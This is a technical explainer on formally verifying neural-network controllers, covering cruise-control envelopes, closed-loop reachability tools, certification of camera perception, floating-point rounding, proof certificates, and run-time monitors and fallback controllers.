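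As with ACAS Xu, proving such open-loop properties doesn't show that the system avoids a crash. Demarchi and colleagues chose the properties because they seem sensible, and did not derive them from the car's motion. Oddly, the formulas compute the safe distance from the relative speed, although the same paper first defines it from the car's own speed.

### A control envelope

The ARCH proof accounts for the car's motion, but only for five seconds. If the lead car kept braking, an ego car that held its speed would satisfy the specification for those five seconds and violate it less than two seconds later. A longer horizon would help, but no finite horizon covers a trip of unknown length.

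*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method that gives a safety guarantee for unlimited time. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that specifies which commands are safe in each state. The envelope usually allows many commands, so one proof about it covers every controller that follows it.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) explains the idea with a car whose controller chooses its velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. The car's position p must stay positive. A velocity is safe if p + T·v is positive, because the car then can't reach zero before the controller chooses again. If every choice obeys this rule, the position stays positive for as long as the car drives.

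The cruise-control envelope works in the same way, but it also has to allow for the distance needed to brake. Teuber and colleagues assume that the lead car drives at a constant speed. Let p be the gap, v the relative speed (negative when the cars are getting closer) and B the strongest possible braking. The ego car needs a distance of v²/(2B) to slow down to the lead car's speed, so the envelope requires

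p > 0 and p ≥ v²/(2B)

This condition is an invariant, meaning that once it holds, every permitted command keeps it true. Full braking is always permitted, and under it v changes at rate B, so 2Bp − v² changes at rate 2Bv − 2vB = 0. The gap therefore never becomes shorter than the braking distance.

The controller may choose another acceleration if the car will still have enough room to brake at the next decision. Let a be the rate at which v changes, so that braking makes a positive. After T seconds, the gap will be p + Tv + T²a/2 and the relative speed v + Ta, so the condition is

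p + Tv + T²a/2 > (v + Ta)²/(2B)

A second condition rules out commands under which the gap would close and reopen between two decisions.

Teuber and colleagues used T = 0.1 and B = 100. With these values, a car with a gap of 5 and a relative speed of −25 has a braking distance of 625/200 = 3.125, which is less than the gap, so the state satisfies the invariant. If the car held its speed, the gap after 0.1 seconds would be 2.5, which is less than the braking distance, so the envelope excludes this action. Solving the inequality for a gives a minimum braking of 21.6, about a fifth of the car's full braking power.

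To verify a network, we then only need to check that the envelope permits the network's command for every p and v that satisfy the invariant. This is an open-loop property, so the verifier doesn't need to follow the car through time. Teuber and colleagues prove that a network with this property keeps the closed loop safe for an unlimited time. Their proof about the car's motion can be reused for every new network. It uses differential dynamic logic, a formal logic for systems that combine programs with physical motion. A program called ModelPlex automatically derives the formula for permitted commands from the envelope.

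### Checking a curved boundary with linear tools

The envelope contains squares and products of p, v and a, but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues' tool, N³V, therefore encloses each nonlinear constraint between piecewise-linear bounds computed with OVERT. It divides the problem into queries that an ordinary ReLU verifier can handle, 20 in the case of the cruise controller.

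The linear bounds can produce false alarms, so N³V checks each alarm exactly. It tests the original nonlinear constraints on the region of inputs around the alarm where the network is affine, so the check doesn't get harder as the network grows. Checking alarms exactly makes the method complete as well as sound.

Teuber and colleagues trained two cruise controllers with reinforcement learning, one with two layers of 64 ReLU neurons and the other with four such layers. They covered gaps from 0 to 100 and relative speeds from −200 to 200. The table shows how long N³V took with different approximations of the nonlinear constraints.

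| Approximation of the nonlinear constraints | Two layers | Four layers | Four layers, retrained | False alarms for the four-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 65 s | 228 s | 277 s | 5,658 |
| Coarse | 47 s | 87 s | 124 s | 1,889 |
| Medium | 53 s | 300 s | 70 s | 5,604 |
| Fine | 92 s | 139 s | 102 s | 1,306 |

The coarse approximation was always faster than leaving the constraints out, but finer ones did not reliably save more time. Finer approximations create more queries, and on the four-layer network the medium setting produced almost three times as many false alarms as the coarse one. Teuber and colleagues suspect that their adjustments to OVERT's bounds sometimes make the bounds looser, even at finer settings.

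### What the check found

The four-layer network was unsafe. It gave a forbidden command for about 3% of its inputs, and N³V listed all the regions where this happened. Some of these commands led to crashes in simulation. One crash came from a wrong command near a gap of 5 and a relative speed of −25, the state in the example above.

Teuber and colleagues also used the list of unsafe regions to train the network further, starting about 13% of the runs inside them. After two rounds, N³V proved the network safe everywhere except for gaps below 0.08 with relative speeds between −2 and 0.1. An emergency-braking controller can take over in this small region.

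*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* used this cruise-control problem in November 2026 to test ReachECO, a method that repairs unsafe controllers. The repairs were concentrated near the boundary of the states from which a crash is unavoidable, although ReachECO was not given that boundary. This is expected because a car with little more than its braking distance left has few safe commands.

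States near the boundary are also hard for closed-loop tools to verify. Teuber and colleagues gave four such tools 0.009% of the states N³V had covered. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving, and JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR returned "unknown". The comparison dates from the 2022 competition, and at least JuliaReach and CORA have since changed, so the times are out of date.

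Teuber and colleagues tried to use NNV to prove that the car never leaves the invariant, but NNV needs sets with flat sides and the invariant's boundary is curved. This underlying problem is harder to fix with a faster tool. A larger set with flat sides would include states outside the invariant, from which a crash may be unavoidable, so the proof would fail. A smaller set leaves out states near the boundary, which are the most dangerous. With one such set, NNV "verified" part of the state space for the retrained network, but also for the original network, which was known to be unsafe.

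VerSAILLE's guarantee covers the car only while its gap and relative speed stay within the checked ranges, so it no longer applies if the lead car pulls more than 100 ahead. The assumed braking power is also unrealistic. If the units are meters and seconds, B = 100 is about ten times what an ordinary car can achieve. The proof of the envelope holds for any positive B, but changing B means checking the network again and probably retraining it.

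Neither guarantee implies the other. The ARCH result covers a lead car that brakes, but only for five seconds and a narrow range of starting states. VerSAILLE's guarantee has no time limit and covers almost all states in its range from which braking can still prevent a crash, but it assumes that the lead car never brakes.

### Following a car by camera

Both also assume that the controller knows the true gap. In *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, Wang, Huang and Zhu drop this assumption in a simulated following-distance problem. The ego car uses a five-layer convolutional ReLU network to estimate the gap from 24 × 48 pixel camera images, and a linear controller turns the estimates into commands. The network is the sensor here, not the controller, but the bounding problem is much the same.

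The car is safe if its speed stays between 0.1 and 0.7 and its gap to the lead car stays between 0.5 and 1.9. The lead car's speed varies randomly between 0.2 and 0.6. An invariant-set analysis of the closed loop showed that the car stays safe if the error in the estimated gap never exceeds 0.14.

Wang and colleagues divide the error into two parts. The first is the network's inaccuracy on clean images, which was at most 0.0730 on their dataset. The second is the additional error from changing each pixel by at most 2/255 of its full range. They need a limit on the second part that holds for every possible image, which they call global robustness.

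Their method compares two copies of the same network, one with the original image and one with the altered image. The construction resembles Xiang and Shao's, except that they compare two networks on one input. Bounding each copy separately and subtracting the results would be very loose, so the method also keeps track of the difference at every neuron. If a pre-activation changes by Δz, the output of ReLU changes by an amount between 0 and Δz. When Δz lies between −m and m, this gives

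Δr ≤ 0.5·(Δz + m)

We can try this on the two-neuron network from the first section, with inputs in the square and changes of up to 0.1 in each input. Each copy's output lies in [0, 3] according to DeepPoly, so subtracting the ranges shows only that the output changes by at most 3. With the differences, m is 0.2 for both neurons, and

Δr1 + Δr2 ≤ 0.5·(Δz1 + Δz2) + 0.2 = e1 + 0.2 ≤ 0.3

where e1 is the change in x1. The true maximum is 0.2.

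For the camera network, the method proved that altering the image changes the estimated gap by at most 0.0568. Adding the two parts gives

0.0730 + 0.0568 = 0.1298

which is within the limit of 0.14. Wang and colleagues conclude that the system is safe under the assumed image changes.

The second number is a proven bound, but the first is only the largest error in a finite set of images, and the error on a new image could be larger. The budget allows an error of up to 0.0832 on a clean image, only 14% more than the largest in the dataset. The conclusion is best read as a proof that image changes of this size are harmless if the network is never much less accurate than it was on the dataset.

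Simulated attacks on the images agreed with the calculation. With changes of up to 2/255, the error stayed within 0.14 and the car stayed safe. At 5/255 the error sometimes exceeded 0.14, and at 10/255 the car reached unsafe states. The certified level is therefore within a factor of five of one that causes failures in simulation.

Later work on cruise control has mostly described perception errors with probabilities. *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) estimates the gap with several networks and uses conformal prediction to bound the error. The controller accounts for this bound when it plans. The bound comes with a stated probability, which addresses the weak point in Wang and colleagues' budget but makes the safety guarantee statistical too.

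In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025), the measurements have normally distributed errors, and the perception system sometimes fails to detect the lead car. The controller can't correct the gap during a failure, but the system can still be stable in a probabilistic sense if the random switching between detection and failure allows the controller to recover. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) instead corrects the perception system's output while the car is driving, using a system that combines cruise control with lane keeping.

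Sensor error could also be added to the ARCH benchmark, which has none. The simplest way would be to bound how much an error in the readings can change the network's command, as Wang and colleagues do for images, and widen the command interval by that amount in every control period. If we ignore how the controller would respond to the changed motion, each 0.1 m/s² of widening would reduce the margin by about 1.7 m over five seconds. Treating the error as an extra input to the network, as described earlier, would give tighter sets.

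## What the guarantee covers and where it stops

A closed-loop proof is an argument with four premises:

1. The initial state and every sensor error lie in the assumed sets.
2. The bounds are sound, so the computed sets contain everything the model allows.
3. The plant model allows every motion the real plant can make.
4. The deployed network gives the same commands as the analyzed one, at the same times.

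If all four are true, the real machine stays inside the computed reachable sets until the end of the horizon, so it meets the specification if those sets do.

A verifier checks only the second premise. The others concern sensors, machinery and software, so engineers have to support them with measurements and safeguards. If each premise has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 4%. The machine may still be safe if a premise is false, but the proof no longer shows that it is.

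### Initial states outside the proved set

Li and colleagues define α,β-CROWN's guarantee as F(x) > 0 for all x in a box. The guarantee doesn't cover points outside the box, which may still be safe.

In the 2026 ARCH competition, Sasaki and colleagues report three problems that a tool could prove only after shrinking the initial set.

| Problem | Tool | Specified ranges | Proved ranges | Share of the specified volume |
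|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | JuliaReach | ±0.4 for six variables | ±0.004 | One trillionth |
| Cart-pole | CORA | ±0.1 or ±0.05 for four variables | 40% of each | 2.6% |
| Spacecraft docking | JuliaReach | ±0.28 for two velocities | ±0.14 | 25% |

The quadrotor has to climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there. JuliaReach proved this only for initial positions and velocities in ranges 100 times narrower than specified. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it for the full ranges, although CROWN-Reach had to cut them into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. So the initial states that JuliaReach left out were also safe, at least in the model, and it left them out because its overapproximations were too loose.

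No tool proved that the cart-pole controller works from the full initial set, and none found a violation, so nobody knows whether it works from the unverified 97.4%.

The docking result shows that volume can be a misleading measure. The spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that rises with its distance from the target. At the closest starting point the limit is about 0.403, and the highest initial speed is 0.396. Halving the velocity ranges lowers the highest initial speed to 0.198, so the proof leaves out the starting states that come closest to breaking the limit.

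Even the full quadrotor proof covers only starting states in which the other six state variables, the drone's angles and rotation rates, are exactly zero. It does not cover a drone that starts with a tilt of a thousandth of a radian.

The best reply to this objection is that an engineer can choose the set to fit the machine and split it to find which parts a tool can verify. Sensor errors are harder to bound this way, because a bound estimated from data may be too small for the next reading.

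### Rounding errors

The soundness proofs for most bounding methods assume exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits (about seven in the common 32-bit format) and round off the rest. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, distinguishes the effect of this rounding on the verifier's own calculation from its effect on the network's execution.

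Rounding in the verifier can make an upper bound slightly too low. Directed rounding prevents this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the interval always contains the exact result. But it can be slow on ordinary processors, and PyTorch, a library many verifiers use to run on graphics processors, doesn't support it.

*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* presents JET, a solver that uses directed rounding on a graphics processor. In July 2026, Tsao and Talbot compared it with four other verifiers on nine problems from a benchmark designed to catch wrong answers. They switched off the verifiers' initial search for counterexamples so that the result depended on the main solving method. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT each reported two unsafe networks as safe on at least one type of processor. JET made no errors but solved only two of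 the nine problems within five minutes.

α,β-CROWN had solved the whole benchmark correctly in the 2025 competition, with its counterexample search on. Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong answers to rounding, though their test doesn't rule out ordinary programming mistakes. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already used rounding to find false proofs by two verifiers.

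Rounding in the network can invalidate a proof even if the verifier makes no errors. In the two-neuron example, if x1 lies between 0 and 0.54 and x2 is 0, the output is at most 1.08, which meets a limit of 1.1. Rounding could break this guarantee if the first neuron added one million to its result and the output layer subtracted it again.

In exact arithmetic, this changes nothing. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so the network stores 1,000,000.54 as 1,000,000.5625. At x1 = 0.54, the output becomes 1.1025 or 1.125, depending on the order of the additions, and both values exceed the limit.

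Murray made a similar change to three image classifiers. On a digit classifier, a formally verified certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and Murray found violations for 24 of those certified images. On another classifier, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false. The changes lowered each classifier's accuracy by less than two percentage points, so an accuracy test might not reveal them.

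On the original classifiers, Murray found no false certificates for test images at the usual size of input change, and found them for other images only when the change was about 0.000002 or less. Rounding therefore seems to be a minor problem for ordinary networks but a serious one if an attacker can alter the weights.

Murray bounds how far the floating-point outputs can differ from the exact ones and requires that much extra margin. The check takes milliseconds per image and rejects few valid certificates on most of the models. It works for ReLU, whose output never needs rounding, but doesn't yet cover sigmoid or tanh. Murray's theory has a machine-checked proof, but the program that applies it does not.

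A controller's proof can include a similar allowance. In the cruise-control problem, commands that were always 0.001 m/s² too high would use up less than 2 cm of the margin, but the cart-pole problem leaves far less room for such an allowance.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests a more direct approach, applying general software verifiers to the network's program code. Of 912 tasks, the configuration with the most correct answers solved 375 but also raised 69 false alarms. The best configuration with no wrong answers solved 162.

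Rounding also led the organizers of the 2026 neural-network verification competition to change its rules. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the constraints only within a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could prove a specification while another found a counterexample to it, and both answers could count as correct. The organizers now check the inputs without tolerance. A counterexample whose output needs a tolerance of up to 0.0001 still earns points, but no longer counts against another tool's proof.

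### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers are large programs, and bugs can make their answers wrong too. In the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. One remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program can check.

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the conditions such a checker tests. Let v be the list of all the network's variables, and let A·v ≤ b be the linear constraints on them. To prove that g·v is at most β, the verifier supplies a list of multipliers λ that satisfies

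λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = gᵀ, λᵀb ≤ β

In the two-neuron example, three of the constraints are

r1 − 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 ≤ 1

r2 − 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 ≤ 1

x1 ≤ 1

With all three multipliers equal to 1, adding the constraints gives r1 + r2 ≤ 3. The checker can confirm this by repeating the addition, regardless of how the verifier found the multipliers. The first two constraints are the triangles' upper lines, which depend on the neuron ranges, so the checker also needs proofs of those ranges. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes writing the multipliers as fractions so that the checker can use exact arithmetic.

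If the verifier splits the problem into cases, each case needs its own proof, and the full proof can become extremely large. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, remove steps that the proof doesn't need. Their best method makes proofs 37% to 82% smaller and reduces checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. For verifiers that analyze a simplified network, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) adds a second proof, which shows that the simplified network overapproximates the original.

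The proof checker has to be reliable too. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the verifier Marabou checked its proofs with floating-point arithmetic, which reintroduces rounding. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first checker for neural-network verification that has itself been proved correct. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

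Even a perfect checker confirms only the network's behavior in exact arithmetic. The network that adds and subtracts one million would pass despite its rounding error, so that error needs a separate bound.

### The real plant

A proof about a model can't show that the model is right. A collision-avoidance problem in the ARCH competition shows how much can depend on one modeling choice. Neural networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can usually choose among several accelerations that follow the advice. The specification requires the aircraft to be more than 100 feet above or below an intruder at each of the next ten steps, whatever the pilot chooses.

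Some tools can't efficiently track every choice a pilot could make, so Sasaki and colleagues allow them to fix one rule for the pilot. For an initial climb rate of −22.5, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety for a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration, but found a violation for a pilot who always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. The safety proof was correct, but it didn't show that the system meets the specification, which covers both pilots.

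In the unicycle problem, a disturbance of up to 0.0001 affects the vehicle's acceleration. JuliaReach treats it as an unknown constant, so the proof doesn't cover a disturbance that changes during the run.

The usual remedy is to add a disturbance to the model, large enough to cover the difference between the model and the plant's measured motion. This weakens the third premise, which makes it easier to believe, but it also enlarges the reachable sets. The size of the disturbance comes from those measurements, which may not include the worst conditions.

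### Timing and the deployed network

The single-pendulum problem shows that the timing of commands can change the verification result. The pendulum starts at an angle between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright. From 0.5 to 1 second after the start, the angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian. The controller updates the torque every 0.05 seconds.

CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved the specification, but immrax, which uses continuous updates, found a violation. In a simulation from the highest initial angle and speed, the pendulum did not fall below 1 radian in time.

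Both results can be correct because they concern different closed loops. Surprisingly, faster feedback doesn't help here, possibly because the sampled controller holds each torque for a while and so pushes harder than one that eases off as the pendulum approaches upright.

A similar discrepancy may exist in the attitude-control problem, which the three other tools proved. However, the competition report lists immrax's result as a violation in its table and as a proof in its text.

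A real controller also takes time to compute each command, and its updates may be irregular. A proof for updates every 0.05 seconds doesn't automatically cover updates every 0.06 seconds. The analysis could include a range of update times, but this would enlarge the sets.

The network can change between analysis and deployment. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) explain in *TorchLean* that engineers usually export a trained network to another format before verifying it. The exported version may lose parts of the original program or use different conventions for scaling and arranging the data. These mistakes may not cause an error message.

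For example, the analyzed command for the ReLU controller in TORA, the cart problem discussed earlier, is the network's output minus 10. A deployed program could easily leave out the subtraction, and it would then run the verified network but give the wrong commands.

TorchLean defines the network once, in the proof assistant Lean, and uses that definition to run and verify it. Lean can also check bounds from outside verifiers against the same definition. Some gaps remain because Lean does not verify the fast routines for graphics processors.

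### Checks during operation

Some premises can fail while the machine is running, so many designs include a run-time monitor. The simplest monitor checks whether each reading is within the range that the proof covers, with a margin for sensor error. If the proof covers x1 between 0.6 and 1 and readings can be off by up to 0.1, the monitor should accept only readings between 0.7 and 0.9. This check works only if the error limit is right, since a sensor stuck at 0.8 would pass every time, even if x1 had left the range.

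A monitor that reacts only after the state has left the certified region may act too late. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that computes the region the system could reach next and checks whether the safety conditions still hold there. If they don't, it activates a fail-safe before the system leaves the certified region. This depends on an accurate plant model over the monitor's lookahead period.

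Loose bounds matter here because they produce oversized sets, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that oversized sets make a monitor take control away too early. The calculation must also finish within one control period, and tight methods are usually too slow for that. Even the fastest cruise-control analysis with sampled commands took about five control periods. A monitor would not need to look a full five seconds ahead, but it would probably run on a slower computer.

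When a check fails, the Simplex architecture switches to a simpler controller that engineers have already verified. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that the switch must happen while the machine is in a state from which this fallback controller can recover. For simple plants, mathematical methods can find a region that lies entirely inside the set of recoverable states. A neural network can also estimate the set, but its estimate may include states from which recovery is impossible.

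The fallback also depends on the plant model. In the cruise-control example with a relative speed of −25, full braking needs a distance of about 3 at the assumed braking power. At a tenth of that power it needs 31, so a switch that is early enough under the model would come much too late at the lower power.

A monitor can also check the controller's commands. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes shielding, which rejects or changes an unsafe command without necessarily replacing the controller. The monitor can test each command against the formula that ModelPlex derives from a control envelope. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* notes that this works even if the controller is a black box.

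For the car that chooses its velocity v at least every T seconds, the monitor checks before each move that p + T·v is positive, where p is the car's position, so the network doesn't need to be verified. If the position reading can be 0.1 too high, the monitor should require p + T·v to exceed 0.1. It also needs a safe command for when the network's command fails the test.

An invariant set can remove the time limit without a monitor. Take the one-neuron plant from the closed-loop section, whose next state is

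x − 0.5·max(0, x + e)

with e between −0.1 and 0.1. If x lies in [−0.1, 2], the next state lies in [−0.1, 1.05]. This is inside the original interval, so the state never leaves [−0.1, 2].

If the sensor gets worse, we can widen the bounds. With errors of up to 0.2, the interval [−0.2, 2] is invariant. A specification that the state never falls below −0.15 would follow from the first invariant but not from this one, so the engineer would have to restrict the machine's use or improve the sensor.

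The invariant also depends on the plant model. If the real plant has a drift that lowers the state by 0.01 at every step, then once the state is below −0.1, the neuron's output is always 0 and the controller does not counteract the drift. The state then falls by 1 every 100 steps. If the model had included this drift, no bounded interval would have been invariant, and the analysis would have exposed the problem.

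ReachECO, the repair method from the cruise-control section, also avoids run-time checks. It corrects the controller in advance and verifies it again, so the machine needs no monitor or backup controller, according to *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. This makes deployment simpler, but without some other check, nothing would detect during operation that an assumption behind the guarantee was false.

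### Are narrow guarantees useful?

One could reasonably argue that these guarantees are of little practical use. The cruise-control proof covers five seconds, and the quadrotor proof requires a drone that starts perfectly level. The ARCH controllers have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. An engineer could spend the same effort testing the real machine under a much wider range of conditions, which would also test the plant and the software. A label such as "verified" may also make people overconfident if they don't read its conditions.

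All evidence about safety has limits, and an advantage of a proof is that its limits are explicit. A million successful test drives don't show which untested conditions are safe. A proof gives ranges that a monitor can check and a prediction that measurements can contradict. If the machine's true state is ever outside the computed reachable set, at least one of the proof's premises is false, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. A test that only records crashes would not detect this.

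The second argument is stronger when the proved ranges include the conditions the machine will meet, and when the machine can respond safely if it leaves those ranges. The quadrotor proof doesn't meet the first condition because it assumes the drone starts with exactly zero tilt, which no real drone does. Sasaki and colleagues suggest larger networks, richer plants and harder specifications for future competitions. Allowing a realistic range for the drone's initial angles would probably do more than these changes to make the results useful.
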